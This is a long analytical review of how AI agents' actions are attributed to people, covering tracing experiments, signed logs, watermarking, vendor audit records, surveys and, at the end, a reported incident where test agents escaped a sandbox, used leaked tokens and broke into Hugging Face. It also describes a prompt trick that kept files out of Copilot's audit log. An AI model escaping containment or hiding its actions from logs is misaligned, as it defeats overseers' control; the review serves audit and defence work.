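These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text instead assigns the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid. The table is probably right about the ambiguity because, according to the paper, each delegation in the sub-agent workflow had a single connected trace, which would leave a trace-based method with no ambiguity.

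### Why low ambiguity can come with 6% recall

The trace-only method has an ambiguity of 1 because it always produces one answer, in which each trace is a separate task. But in the parallel-reads workflow, a typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces. If the pieces were equal in size, each would hold about 3% of the events, which is close to the recall in the table. In the retry workflow, a typical delegation was split into 55 pieces, and recall was even lower.

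A low ambiguity score therefore shows only that a method gives a definite answer, which may be wrong. For example, an investigator who follows the trace from Ana's payroll export might find one query and its result. Nothing in the trace indicates that the task had 34 other pieces, so the investigator could reasonably conclude that the query was the whole task.

The ambiguity scores are also hard to interpret. If ambiguity were the number of groupings that fit the log, all three methods should have the same score, because they used the same logs. The scores should also be far higher, since the proof implies that six events and two delegations already allow 62 groupings, and each further event roughly doubles the number. The paper's figures probably count only the groupings each method generates, so 107,718 is not the number of possible explanations an investigator would face.

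High recall can mislead too. The hybrid method has a recall of 1 throughout, but so would a method that put every event in the log into one group. If Ana's task and Ben's task each produce 40 events in the same two minutes and a method groups all 80 together, recall is perfect for each task, even though half of the events in the group belong to the other task.

Mishra and Sharad say that the methods merge overlapping delegations that share tools. Precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, would reveal this error, but the two report only recall. The experiment therefore measures how often ordinary logs lose track of a person's actions, but not how often they attribute someone else's actions to that person, which is the more harmful mistake.

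### What the gateway's perfect score means

With the gateway's delegation identifiers, ambiguity and recall are both 1 for every event that passes through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad state that this follows from the design and that the experiment was meant to measure how badly the other methods do. The gateway writes the identifier on each event and also supplies the experiment's true answer, so if it attached the wrong identifier, the answer key would contain the same error. The planted-action test avoids this by keeping a separate ledger.

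The perfect score also covers only the calls that the gateway observes. In the generator, each call had an 80% chance of going through it, so recall over all calls would be about 0.8. Complete records of a delegation would be much rarer. The smallest delegations had 20 events, and if each event is captured independently, the chance of capturing all 20 is:

`0.80^20 ≈ 0.01`
`0.95^20 ≈ 0.36`

The second line uses the small deployment's 95% coverage. Even at that level, an investigator who asked for everything done under one of Ana's delegations would usually get an incomplete list. The paper responds that gaps can be visible if a company keeps an inventory of its agents' tools. A listed tool that produces no events while a delegation is active may be missing records. This check works for a tool that records nothing, but not for one that leaves out every fifth call.

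The generator leaves out calls at random, whereas a person with something to hide would choose which calls to hide. The paper discusses an insider who splits one job into eleven delegations, ten that each read a single document and one that shares the results. Each delegation looks harmless on its own, but the paper argues that searching the records by person would still reveal the pattern, because all eleven lead back to the same human. That seems right if the gateway has recorded the person correctly, but the experiment didn't test it.

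Mishra and Sharad chose the generator's settings to make the other methods fail, and describe the ranges as a stress test. According to the paper, the time-window and hybrid methods become systematically ambiguous once more than about 20% of users have overlapping delegations. A recall of 6% is therefore not an estimate for a typical company, where traces may be more complete and tasks may overlap less. Both work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco, so their employer could benefit if companies log more.

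Tracing did best in the sub-agent workflow, which is the closest to Ana's case. The paper attributes this to the artificial setup, which kept each delegation in one trace. Sub-agents that run in separate environments often start new traces, so the result may not carry over to real systems. The experiment shows that tracing fails when traces break, but it doesn't show that tracing does worse with sub-agents in real systems, because the generator did not break traces when one agent delegated to another.

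### What delegation records cost

In the small deployment, the extra fields increased the average event size by 72%, from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway's extra work took 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile.

Storage is the larger overhead. The generator's settings range from 200,000 delegations a day with 20 events each to two million with 500 events each. At 247 extra bytes per event, this adds about 1 to 247 gigabytes a day. According to the paper, its overhead figures will probably rise in full-scale use.

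Searches took about as long to run with the new fields as without them, but they were simpler to write. An investigator needs 5 to 14 operations, such as joining two tools' records or matching user names, to answer a question from ordinary logs, and 1 to 3 with delegation identifiers. Mishra and Sharad counted these operations from sample search plans and did not time analysts, so the counts don't measure how many hours a company would save.

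### Signed records at the moment of the call

Logs also need protection against later changes. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that checks and records each call before it runs, signing each record and linking it to the previous one with a hash. The tool examines the text of the call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

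Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's three authors, report that over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of the total. The delay in the gateway experiment was much shorter, but the two are not comparable. Aegis's figure includes a network request, the risk scan and the policy check, while the gateway only attached identifiers and wrote the event.

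Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With only 48 attacks tested, the true share of attacks that get through could still be about 6%, even if the hand-picked attacks were a fair sample of real ones.

None of these numbers measures attribution. The records identify the immediate executor and the session, but not the full delegation chain above them. For Ana's export, Aegis could produce a signed record that the retrieval sub-agent made the call, but the record would not reliably link the call to the planning agent or to Ana. Nian and colleagues list run-time recording of the full chain as an open problem.

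Aegis also records each call's full arguments and output. That helps an investigator reconstruct the export, but it would put the 412 payroll rows in the log. The gateway in the other experiment avoids this by not logging content, but it provides less evidence about what the agent did with the data.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes combining a protected log with a delegation chain. A proxy would check every tool call against a chain of signed mandates, which specify the tools an agent may use, under what conditions, for how long and on whose behalf. The proxy would log each decision and the evidence for it in a hash-chained record with regular outside timestamps. The paper includes a plan to measure the proxy's overhead, the completeness of its log and the resources needed to check for tampering, but it reports no results.

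### Recovering authorship from the text

An investigator may have no log. Someone may have pasted the output of several agents into an email, or a ticketing system may have removed the agents' names. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) test whether an investigator can tell from the text alone which agent wrote which part.

The method is a form of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Each agent has its own secret key, which is used with the preceding text to slightly raise some scores and lower others. The agent therefore tends to choose words that fit a pattern specific to its key.

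An auditor who holds all the keys can later check how well the text fits each one. Let `x(j, a)` be the fit between token `j` and the pattern of agent `a`. Because a single token reveals almost nothing, the auditor averages over a window of 64 tokens:

`score(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + ... + x(t+63, a)] / 64`

The high and low values should roughly cancel out for an agent that did not write the passage, but they add up for the real author. The auditor then looks for places where the leading score changes sharply, marks a boundary there, and assigns each segment to the agent with the highest score.

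The main test used 484 samples in each of nine settings, with four, five or six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The table compares this with other methods.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Guessing evenly among four to six agents | 17–25% |
| Asking GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-v3.1 | 19–32% |
| Matching text to a profile of each agent, without a watermark | 73–77% |
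| Existing watermarks with a separate key for each agent | 74–84% |
| The new method | 82–87% |

Language models did little better than chance. The new method beat the best existing watermark by about 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the setting. Profile matching did surprisingly well without any embedded signal, probably because the agents in this test had different roles and so wrote in noticeably different ways. Agents that do similar work could be harder to tell apart.

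The signal survived moderate changes to the text. Cutting the text, or translating it into French and back, reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, while translating it into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the segments with unmarked text, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. In these tests the auditor already knew where each segment began, which made the task easier. Nobody tried to remove or forge the signal, and the method assumes that every agent applies its own key honestly. A compromised agent that obtained another agent's key could probably write text that would be attributed to that other agent.

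The watermark appeared to do little harm to output quality. The agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems about as well with it as without it. But each test had only 100 problems, so a drop of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

A more basic limit for tracing actions is that the method identifies which agent wrote a passage, not which agent executed a tool call. If Ana's finished report contains a paragraph about salaries, the watermark might show that the retrieval sub-agent wrote it, but it would not show which agent exported the payroll table, in which role, or for whom. The command that started the export may also be too short to carry a usable signal, since accuracy was lower with 16-token windows than with 64-token ones.

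Nian, Cao and colleagues also recover the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity to the true order of 0.91 to 0.95. This order does not establish the delegation chain. If a planning agent writes the introduction to a report and its sub-agent writes the next paragraph, the sequence is the same as if Ana had given each of them a separate task.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

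In another group of experiments, the logs already identify the agent behind every step, and the goal is to determine which agent caused the task to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people built the other one by hand. The agents were trying to answer difficult questions that required web searches, files and other tools.

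In the benchmark, an agent's mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is responsible.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first and discussed those until they agreed, so the "truth" in this benchmark is a careful judgement.

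Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the same errors. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. The step-by-step method was best for finding the exact step, at 14.2%.

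Accuracy at finding the step fell close to zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently do better. On the hand-built system, however, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were often wrong about single runs. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it is less useful to an investigator who has to explain one particular export.

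These results date from early 2025, so they don't show how well current models would do. The benchmark is still useful for its definition of the problem and its record of how often a random guess is right.

### What the 21.5 to 24.5% figure measures

Nian, Cao and colleagues used Who&When for a second test of their watermark. They removed the agents' names from the logs, used the watermark to restore them, and asked a language model to identify the agent responsible for each failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on which of the three reading methods it used, compared with at most 4.2% without the watermark.

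*Auditable Agents*, a later paper by Nian and colleagues, describes the 21.5% to 24.5% as "agent-level attribution" next to the 82% to 87% from the main test. This lower figure is the share of failures blamed on the right agent, whereas the main test measured the share of tokens assigned to the right author. Both tests used text without names, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how much accuracy falls when names are missing. The lower figure combines mistakes in recovering the names with mistakes in judging the cause, which are common even when the log is intact.

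The watermark test's accuracy of 21.5% to 24.5% on Who&When is probably below chance. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a random guess names the right agent in 29.1% of the Who&When runs from algorithm-built systems and 12.0% of those from the hand-built one, and the watermark test mainly used the algorithm-built systems. Guessing evenly among the four to six agents in the main test would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but that range doesn't apply to the watermark test.

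For the same reason, the comparison with 4.2% is less impressive than it looks. Once the experimenters had renamed every agent "Agent", the model had almost no way to name the right one. An auditor with the list of keys also has a list of the agents, and would have done better by picking an agent at random.

The watermark did better when the names were intact and the experimenters had shuffled the boundaries between messages. Accuracy was then 35% to 37% with the watermark and 25% to 34% without it.

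For undamaged logs without a watermark, the watermark paper reports accuracies of 54.33%, 35.20% and 44.13%, which match to two decimal places the figures Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o a year earlier. However, the watermark paper names Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, as its judge. If the starting figures came from the earlier work, part of the apparent loss in accuracy between undamaged and damaged logs could be due to the change of model.

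### Why cause and authority need separate answers

The original logs in Who&When contain every agent's name, so the paper tests how well methods can identify which agent caused a failure when it is already known who did what. The best method still picked the wrong agent almost half the time.

The answers can also point to different parties. Suppose the planning agent had asked for "all staff cost data" when Ana wanted only totals, and the sub-agent then took on the stronger role without trying a narrower query. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the export. Under the benchmark's rule, the planning agent is responsible because its mistake came first, even though the sub-agent ran the export. A security team might reasonably address the role first, since it would also allow the next badly worded request.

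The benchmark can also miss an access problem because it counts a run as a failure only if the system gets the wrong answer. If the sub-agent exported the payroll table without any right to it and Ana's report came out correct, the run would count as a success, with no failure to explain.

Better causal analysis would still help after an incident, particularly when an injected document may have influenced an agent. But a model's inference about the cause is a weak basis for the executor or principal field in an audit log, because a system can record those fields at the time of the call.

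### Inherited and elevated permissions compared

Of these experiments, only the gateway study varied how authority passes from one agent to another. Its generator gave agents an average of two to five sub-agents and made delegation chains one to four levels deep. Mishra and Sharad report results by workflow, so their results don't show the effect of a longer chain. None of the generator's settings gives an agent a stronger role.

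The test attacks on Aegis included unauthorised tool use, but the tests measured whether Aegis stopped the call, not whether the log named the right party. The watermark tests and Who&When did not vary permissions. None of these studies therefore compares attribution under inherited permissions with attribution under elevated ones.

The difference could be large. The hybrid method in the gateway study relies partly on events having the same user. When an agent uses Ana's token throughout, her name appears on every event, and the method can use it to join pieces that tracing separated. When the sub-agent assumes `db_admin_temp`, the database logs the role instead of her name. The export may then drop out of Ana's group, and if another agent uses the same role within the time window, the method may join that agent's work to the export. The method's perfect recall in the generator may therefore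 not hold for elevated roles.

In a direct comparison, the same agents would perform the same exports once with an inherited token and once in a temporary role, with the tasks, traces and amount of overlap held constant. The comparison would need to report precision as well as recall, because the two routes are likely to produce different errors, as in the example of the forty planted actions.

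## Deployed systems: what the rules require and what agents record

In the experiments, researchers decided what each log would contain. Companies mostly get the fields their software suppliers record, unless a law or standard requires more.

### What rules and standards ask for

A rule can require a record of events without requiring a record of the delegation chain. For Ana's payroll export, an event record only has to show that someone exported 412 rows at a certain time, and the line that names `db_admin_temp` shows this.

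The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but even a complete log may not connect an action to the person who delegated it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate. They found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Article 50 of the Act sets transparency obligations, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. Such rules help people recognise what an AI system has produced. A label on Ana's quarterly report could show that an AI system wrote it, but not who authorised the payroll export behind it.

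In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas. Otsuka and colleagues consider it sound in outline, but it has no implementation guidance, so companies can't derive a list of log fields from it and auditors can't use it to test a log. The US government also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but there is no federal law on AI identity.

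Singapore issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. An earlier Singaporean security addendum covers identity spoofing, in which one party poses as another, and authentication controls against it. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no binding obligations.

Technical standards do not fill the gap. Otsuka and colleagues rated ten protocols, specifications, regulations and guidelines by how well they meet the identity needs of agents. They judged only one entry, WIMSE and SPIFFE, ready for production. These related efforts aim to give each running program a short-lived credential. A service can use that credential to check which program is calling, but not what the program may do or for whom. The survey found no deployed standard for delegation over several hops.

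The most explicit list of what to record comes from an industry body, which cannot compel anyone to follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies be able to attribute every meaningful action to four things:

- the agent's identity
- the human or system that initiated the action
- the authorisation context at the time
- the environment and the policies that applied there

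An entry with all four would be much better than the database's line about Ana's export. It would name Ana and the retrieval sub-agent, and should show the temporary role as part of the authorisation context. But the list doesn't include the planning agent between them, or a delegation identifier to distinguish two tasks that Ana gave on the same day.

### One email in three Microsoft logs

Microsoft has gone further than the rules require in at least one product, its login service Entra, which can now give an agent an identity separate from the user's. Graeber tested what this looks like to an investigator in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. In May 2026 he had an agent identity send an email on behalf of a user account called Matt. The subject was "Here is your invoice" and the recipient was outside the company, as in a typical fraud.

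Reduced to the most important fields, the email system's audit entry was:

`15:27:05  agent=8cd0a10f  user=matt  action=Send  subject="Here is your invoice"`

This entry records the executor and the principal separately, so an investigator who starts from the suspicious email can immediately see that an agent sent it and whose authority it used. An impersonation token would reveal less.

The entry identifies the agent only by a long code. The network address in the entry belongs to Microsoft, so it does not show where the request came from. Graeber needed two more logs to complete the account of what happened.

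| Log | What it contributes | How it connects to the email entry |
|---|---|---|
| Email audit log | User, agent's code, recipient, subject, time | Starting point |
| Graph activity log | The caller's real network address, the interface used, the token's permissions | Token identifier and request identifier |
| Sign-in log | The agent's name, the template it came from, signs that it was acting for a person | Token identifier |

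Graph is the interface programs use to access Microsoft 365 data. The shared identifiers make the match exact, which matters because the times differ. The sign-in log records the agent's login at 15:26:45, while the other two logs show that the system issued the token at 15:21:45. On a busy system, an investigator who matched entries by time could easily have chosen the wrong login.

Even with all three logs, Graeber had to infer that the agent was acting on the user's behalf, because Microsoft provides no field that records this. He inferred it from the combination of two values in the sign-in log. One marks the caller as an agent. The other describes the party the agent was acting for, and is `notAgentic` because Matt is a person. If the agent had used its own account, the second value would have been `agentIDuser`. An analyst who didn't know this could see `notAgentic` and conclude that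 no agent was involved. Graeber advises reproducing each kind of login and studying the logs it creates, so that the analyst already knows what action produced them.

### What the email records leave out

A fourth log contains the consent that let the agent act for Matt, which he gave at 15:06, about 21 minutes before the email. Its type is `AllPrincipals`, Microsoft's term for a grant that covers every user in the organisation, so it works as a standing permission. If the agent sent ten emails that afternoon, all ten would trace back to the same consent, whatever Matt had asked for in each case.

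The token identifier doesn't distinguish tasks either. A program can reuse a token until it expires, so two tasks that Matt assigned within the hour could share an identifier. The logs therefore identify the executor and the principal but may not identify the delegation, in Mishra and Sharad's sense of the word.

None of the entries shows whether Matt approved this particular email. They would look the same whether he read and confirmed it or an instruction hidden in a document caused it.

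The test also shows that an agent's name in a log identifies the credential used, not necessarily the software that acted. The entries list the calling software as PowerShell, a command-line tool for administrators, so Graeber probably sent the email from a script and not from a language model. The logs still attribute the email to "Agent001" because the script used that credential.

Microsoft does limit the damage an agent can do this way. As in *SARC*, the agent can do only what is allowed by both the permissions the company granted it and the user's own permissions.

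### Finding the agents in existing logs

The new fields help only if investigators look for them. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, Entra logs an agent's activity under whichever older type of identity it resembles. Changes to an agent identity appear as events about a "service principal", the identity type Microsoft uses for ordinary programs, while changes to an agent's user account appear as user events. An administrator has to check the `agentType` property to distinguish these from events about other programs and people.

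Agents' logins can appear in any of four sign-in logs, depending on whether the agent used a person's permissions or its own. A program that retrieves audit events through Graph must send an extra header to receive the `agentType` value for an agent's user account. Older scripts will probably lack that header.

Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules and reports do not recognise the new values. A company can therefore record its agents accurately and still receive no alerts about them. Microsoft rates the effort of updating the rules as low because the logs already exist.

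### What four platform logs contain

Each interaction with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, has its own audit record. According to Microsoft, the record shows the user, the time and the program. For custom agents, it also gives the agent's identifier, name and version. It lists every file, email or other resource that Copilot used for its answer, with the type of access and whether it succeeded.

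Two of the fields provide evidence about what caused an action, which most logs lack. One flags an attempt in the user's prompt to get around the model's restrictions. The other marks a resource in which the system detected a prompt injection attack. If a finance document had misled Copilot, an investigator might find that document flagged. A missing flag doesn't rule out an attack, because the detector may have missed it.

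How long these records are kept depends partly on who supplies the AI application. For applications from other companies, Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned on a pay-as-you-go plan. If a company discovers a leak seven months after it happened, the records will be gone unless the company exported them.

GitLab, a platform where developers store and build software, instead organises the record by session in its AI Governance Dashboard, which is in beta. For an agent that runs on GitLab's own platform, the dashboard shows the developer's prompt, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, the model and the project. An investigator can therefore compare the developer's request with what the agent did. In Ana's case, that comparison would show whether she had asked for staff costs.

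The dashboard also covers agents that run on developers' own machines, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but their records are easier to lose. An administrator has to install extra software to collect them, and for Cursor and Codex a background job sends the sessions every 30 minutes. Until a session is sent, it may exist only on a machine the developer controls, where an agent with file system access could delete it. GitLab also offers an "immutable" copy of a session as evidence, but it does not explain what prevents changes, and the copy cannot include entries that GitLab never received.

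The table compares these records with the AWS log described in the section on protocols. "Not listed" means the supplier's description doesn't include the field. The actual records may contain more, particularly for Copilot, where Microsoft lists only some of the common fields.

| Record | User | Agent | Session | Role or permissions | Approval of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Identifier, name and version | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
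| Microsoft Entra agent, across three logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permissions of the token | No, only general consent |
| GitLab dashboard | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the prompt on GitLab's own platform | Not listed | Not listed |
| AWS CloudTrail | If the platform sets a source identity | If the platform puts it in the session name | Yes | Role | No |

All four can link an action to a user, although AWS depends on someone setting the value correctly. Microsoft's and GitLab's records also identify the agent. The four are less good at showing which permissions an agent used. For Ana's export, the Copilot and GitLab fields could identify Ana and the agent without showing that the agent had switched to an administrator role. The AWS log would show the role but might not identify the agent. A company that uses several of these platforms has to combine their records without a shared delegation identifier.

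None of the descriptions includes a field for who approved a particular action. Nian and colleagues found more broadly that current traces rarely represent approvals, retries and handovers between agents as identifiable phases. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, however, 69% of respondents said they require a person to approve access to sensitive data, and 62% said the same of financial transactions. If the approval happens in a chat window or a separate ticketing system, an auditor can't tell from the audit log alone whether an agent followed that rule.

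### The Copilot records without file names

A field that the documentation describes may be empty in the actual records. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot's audit records were unreliable while testing software that used them. His account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes a simple way to reproduce the fault. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the record listed the file, but when he asked it to leave the link to the file out of the summary, Copilot still read the file and the record did not list it.

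Korman writes that this worked on any file, including those a user had never opened through Copilot. An employee planning to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential documents one after another without the documents' names appearing in the log. A file's name could also be left out by accident, since people have ordinary reasons to ask for a summary without links.

Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman calls the log "empty". heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that lacked the file's name. The last two accounts fit together, with Copilot recording that an interaction took place but not which file it used.

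The fault therefore affected the record of what was done more than the record of who did it. An investigator who started with a suspected employee would have found an entry for a conversation with Copilot. But most leak investigations start with the leaked document, and a search for its name would have returned nothing. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the action had coverage but poor fidelity.

Copilot's records normally work well for attribution. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log shows a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access by that user. He considers this correct, because it would be odd to record that the user had opened the file directly. But if the Copilot record is incomplete, there is no ordinary access entry to supply the missing information.

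The wording of a request could change the audit record, which is troubling. The most likely explanation is that the system built its list of files partly from the links in Copilot's answer, although Korman does not report the cause. If so, a gateway like Mishra and Sharad's would probably have avoided the fault, because it would log each file when it handed over the contents, without relying on the answer.

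### Microsoft's response

This account of Microsoft's response comes mainly from Korman. He reported the fault at once, and on 7 July Microsoft marked it as being reproduced. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft had not yet told him of any fix. On 2 August Microsoft announced that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish a day later.

Korman and Microsoft disagreed about disclosure. Korman asked for a CVE number, a public identifier used to track known security flaws. Microsoft declined, at first because customers did not need to install anything and later because it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason is consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the policy. He writes that on 14 August the company told him it had no plans to inform customers.

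That decision affects past investigations as well as future ones. Repairing the software does not by itself fill in old records, so a company that reviewed its logs from early 2025 could have cleared an employee using an incomplete list of files. Korman mentions organisations subject to HIPAA, the US health data law. These organisations may rely on the logs to show who had access to patients' records, and without a notice from Microsoft they had no reason to check them again.

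Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, had already shown the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, as both Korman and heise online note. Anyone who attended that talk could have used it for about a year. Nobody has published a count of the affected records, so Korman's statement that a Copilot customer's log is "probably wrong" is a reasonable guess.

After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros repeated the test independently, asking Copilot to find a recent document, summarise it and leave out any link or reference. This time the audit record listed the files. That is good evidence that the original trick had stopped working, but the test covered only one prompt in one organisation. A company that wants more assurance could plant a set of files and query them in many ways, such as by asking for a translation, a comparison of two documents or a single figure.

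According to the same article, Copilot's conversations also leave compliance records in the user's mailbox, and these now appear to list the files Copilot consulted. An auditor can compare the two sets of records and investigate any file that appears in only one.

More complete records also create a legal risk. The article cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a log of every file Copilot consulted could increase what a company has to produce in a lawsuit. Copilot may open a file briefly while it searches for an answer, and the other side could argue that the file is relevant.

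### Changes to the agent itself

Investigators may also need to know how the agent was configured when it acted. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, failed to log certain administrator actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These actions related to sharing, authentication, logging and publication.

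These settings can determine who uses an agent and how it logs in. Suppose an administrator shares a payroll agent with the whole company on Monday and reverses the change on Wednesday. If the log contains neither change, an investigator who checks on Friday will see an agent that only the payroll team can use, and may rule out everyone else. The failure to log changes to logging settings is worse, because someone could alter what an agent records without leaving a trace of the change.

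Unlike the Copilot fault, this one concerned people's actions. An attribution test that includes only agents' actions would miss it, so the tester should also change permissions and settings and check that those changes are recorded.

### What the 617 security findings show

People found the faults in Microsoft's products by comparing the logs with their own actions. The best-known figure for open-source agents comes from Nian and colleagues, who used a different method. They examined six prominent open-source agent projects and report 617 security findings, an average of about 103 per project. They interpret the number as a sign that many projects do not meet even basic security conditions for auditability.

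Security indirectly makes a system's records more trustworthy. If a flaw let an attacker run commands under an agent's account, the attacker's actions would appear under the agent's name. If the agent can write to its own log, the attacker might also be able to edit that log.

The total number of security findings doesn't measure how well a project records its agents' actions. A project with no known flaws could record nothing except "task completed", which would make its agents' actions harder to trace than those of a project that has a hundred flaws in its web interface but writes a signed record with the full delegation chain for every action.

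Inspection before deployment also has a limit, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. It can examine code and configuration, but it can't establish what happens in an actual run or what the log contains. To find out whether a project's records identify Ana, someone has to run the agent for her and read the log.

They call the figure a lower bound, since an inspection finds only the kinds of problem it covers. That is a fair caution about what the inspection may have missed, but 617 is not a minimum for attribution failures, because the inspection did not count them. The total also can't be used to rank the projects, because a large project will usually produce more findings than a small one of the same quality.

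Nian and colleagues also compared existing approaches to observing and controlling agents, and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. None of the approaches covered all five dimensions of auditability. Because the comparison includes only approaches they chose to survey, it describes published tools and research better than it describes what companies have installed.

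### Where the 28% figure comes from

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, released on 4 February 2026, 28% of organisations said they can trace agent actions to a human sponsor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* repeats this figure.

The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata paid for it and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the data. Strata sells software for managing identities, including those of agents, so it benefits if companies believe they have a problem with agent identity. This is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording, though it does not make the answers false.

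The wording changed as the figure spread. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 28% of respondents can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all environments. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a trade report, uses "an initiating system or human". Strata, which sponsored the survey, changed this to "a human sponsor" in its own summary.

Suppose a company can trace every payroll export to the planning agent's server but not to Ana. Its representative could truthfully say that it can trace actions to a system, and would count towards the 28%. The share that can trace every action to a person may therefore be lower than 28%.

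Another 46% could trace actions in some environments, which, added to the 28%, means that 74% reported at least partial traceability. The remaining respondents either could not trace actions at all (9%) or were unsure (16%).

Strata also claims that nearly 80% of organisations with autonomous agents cannot tell in real time what those agents are doing or who is responsible. This figure appears to come from the 21% who keep a real-time registry of their agents. But a registry lists agents, not their actions, so whether a company keeps one in real time doesn't show whether it has useful logs of what its agents do.

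The sample also makes the figure less certain. The 28% represents about 80 of 285 respondents. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, or 23% to 33%. An online survey is rarely a random sample, and people who worry about agent security may have been more likely to answer.

Many respondents may also have had little to trace. Only 40% worked for organisations with agents in production, while 31% were running pilots or tests and 19% planned to deploy agents within a year. If everyone answered the question about tracing, some answers were predictions. All the answers were also self-assessments, so a respondent whose company logs agents' calls under users' names might sincerely report that it can trace every action to a person, even though the log would be wrong about who acted.

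### How companies identify their agents

A later survey asked which identity an agent uses when it acts, something respondents can check more easily. Aembit, which also sells identity management, commissioned the survey from the Cloud Security Alliance. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports the results. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How the organisation represents an agent | Share |
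|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The most common approach, giving each workload its own identity, is better than a shared account but may not be enough. A workload is one running copy of a program. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish its identity from the identity of an agent and from the authority someone has delegated to that agent. A workload identity can show that a particular process on a particular server called the payroll database, but not whether the process was working for Ana or for Ben.

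Many organisations also let agents use shared accounts or human users' identities, the two practices that lead most directly to missing or wrong names. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's. That is more than twice the 31% that let agents use human identities, so borrowed user accounts can't be the whole explanation. Some companies may give their agents separate identities but, as with Entra's new values, lack monitoring that recognises them.

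The 36% with dedicated identities is higher than the 21.9% that Otsuka and colleagues cite for organisations that treat agents as identities in their own right. The questions differ, and the 36% could include a company that gives one agent its own identity but runs twenty others on a shared account.

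## Incident reports: how real agent actions were traced

A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tested many of these records at once. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

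OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes agents that went beyond the limits of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages. From 8 July, agents used flaws in that store to get onto the internet, where they found leaked credentials. They used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

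### Whose permissions the agents used

The agents acted with several kinds of authority, none of which identified the agent that used it:

- A shared login. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package store so that they could install software.
- Leaked user tokens. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, checked that they worked and passed them on to other agents.
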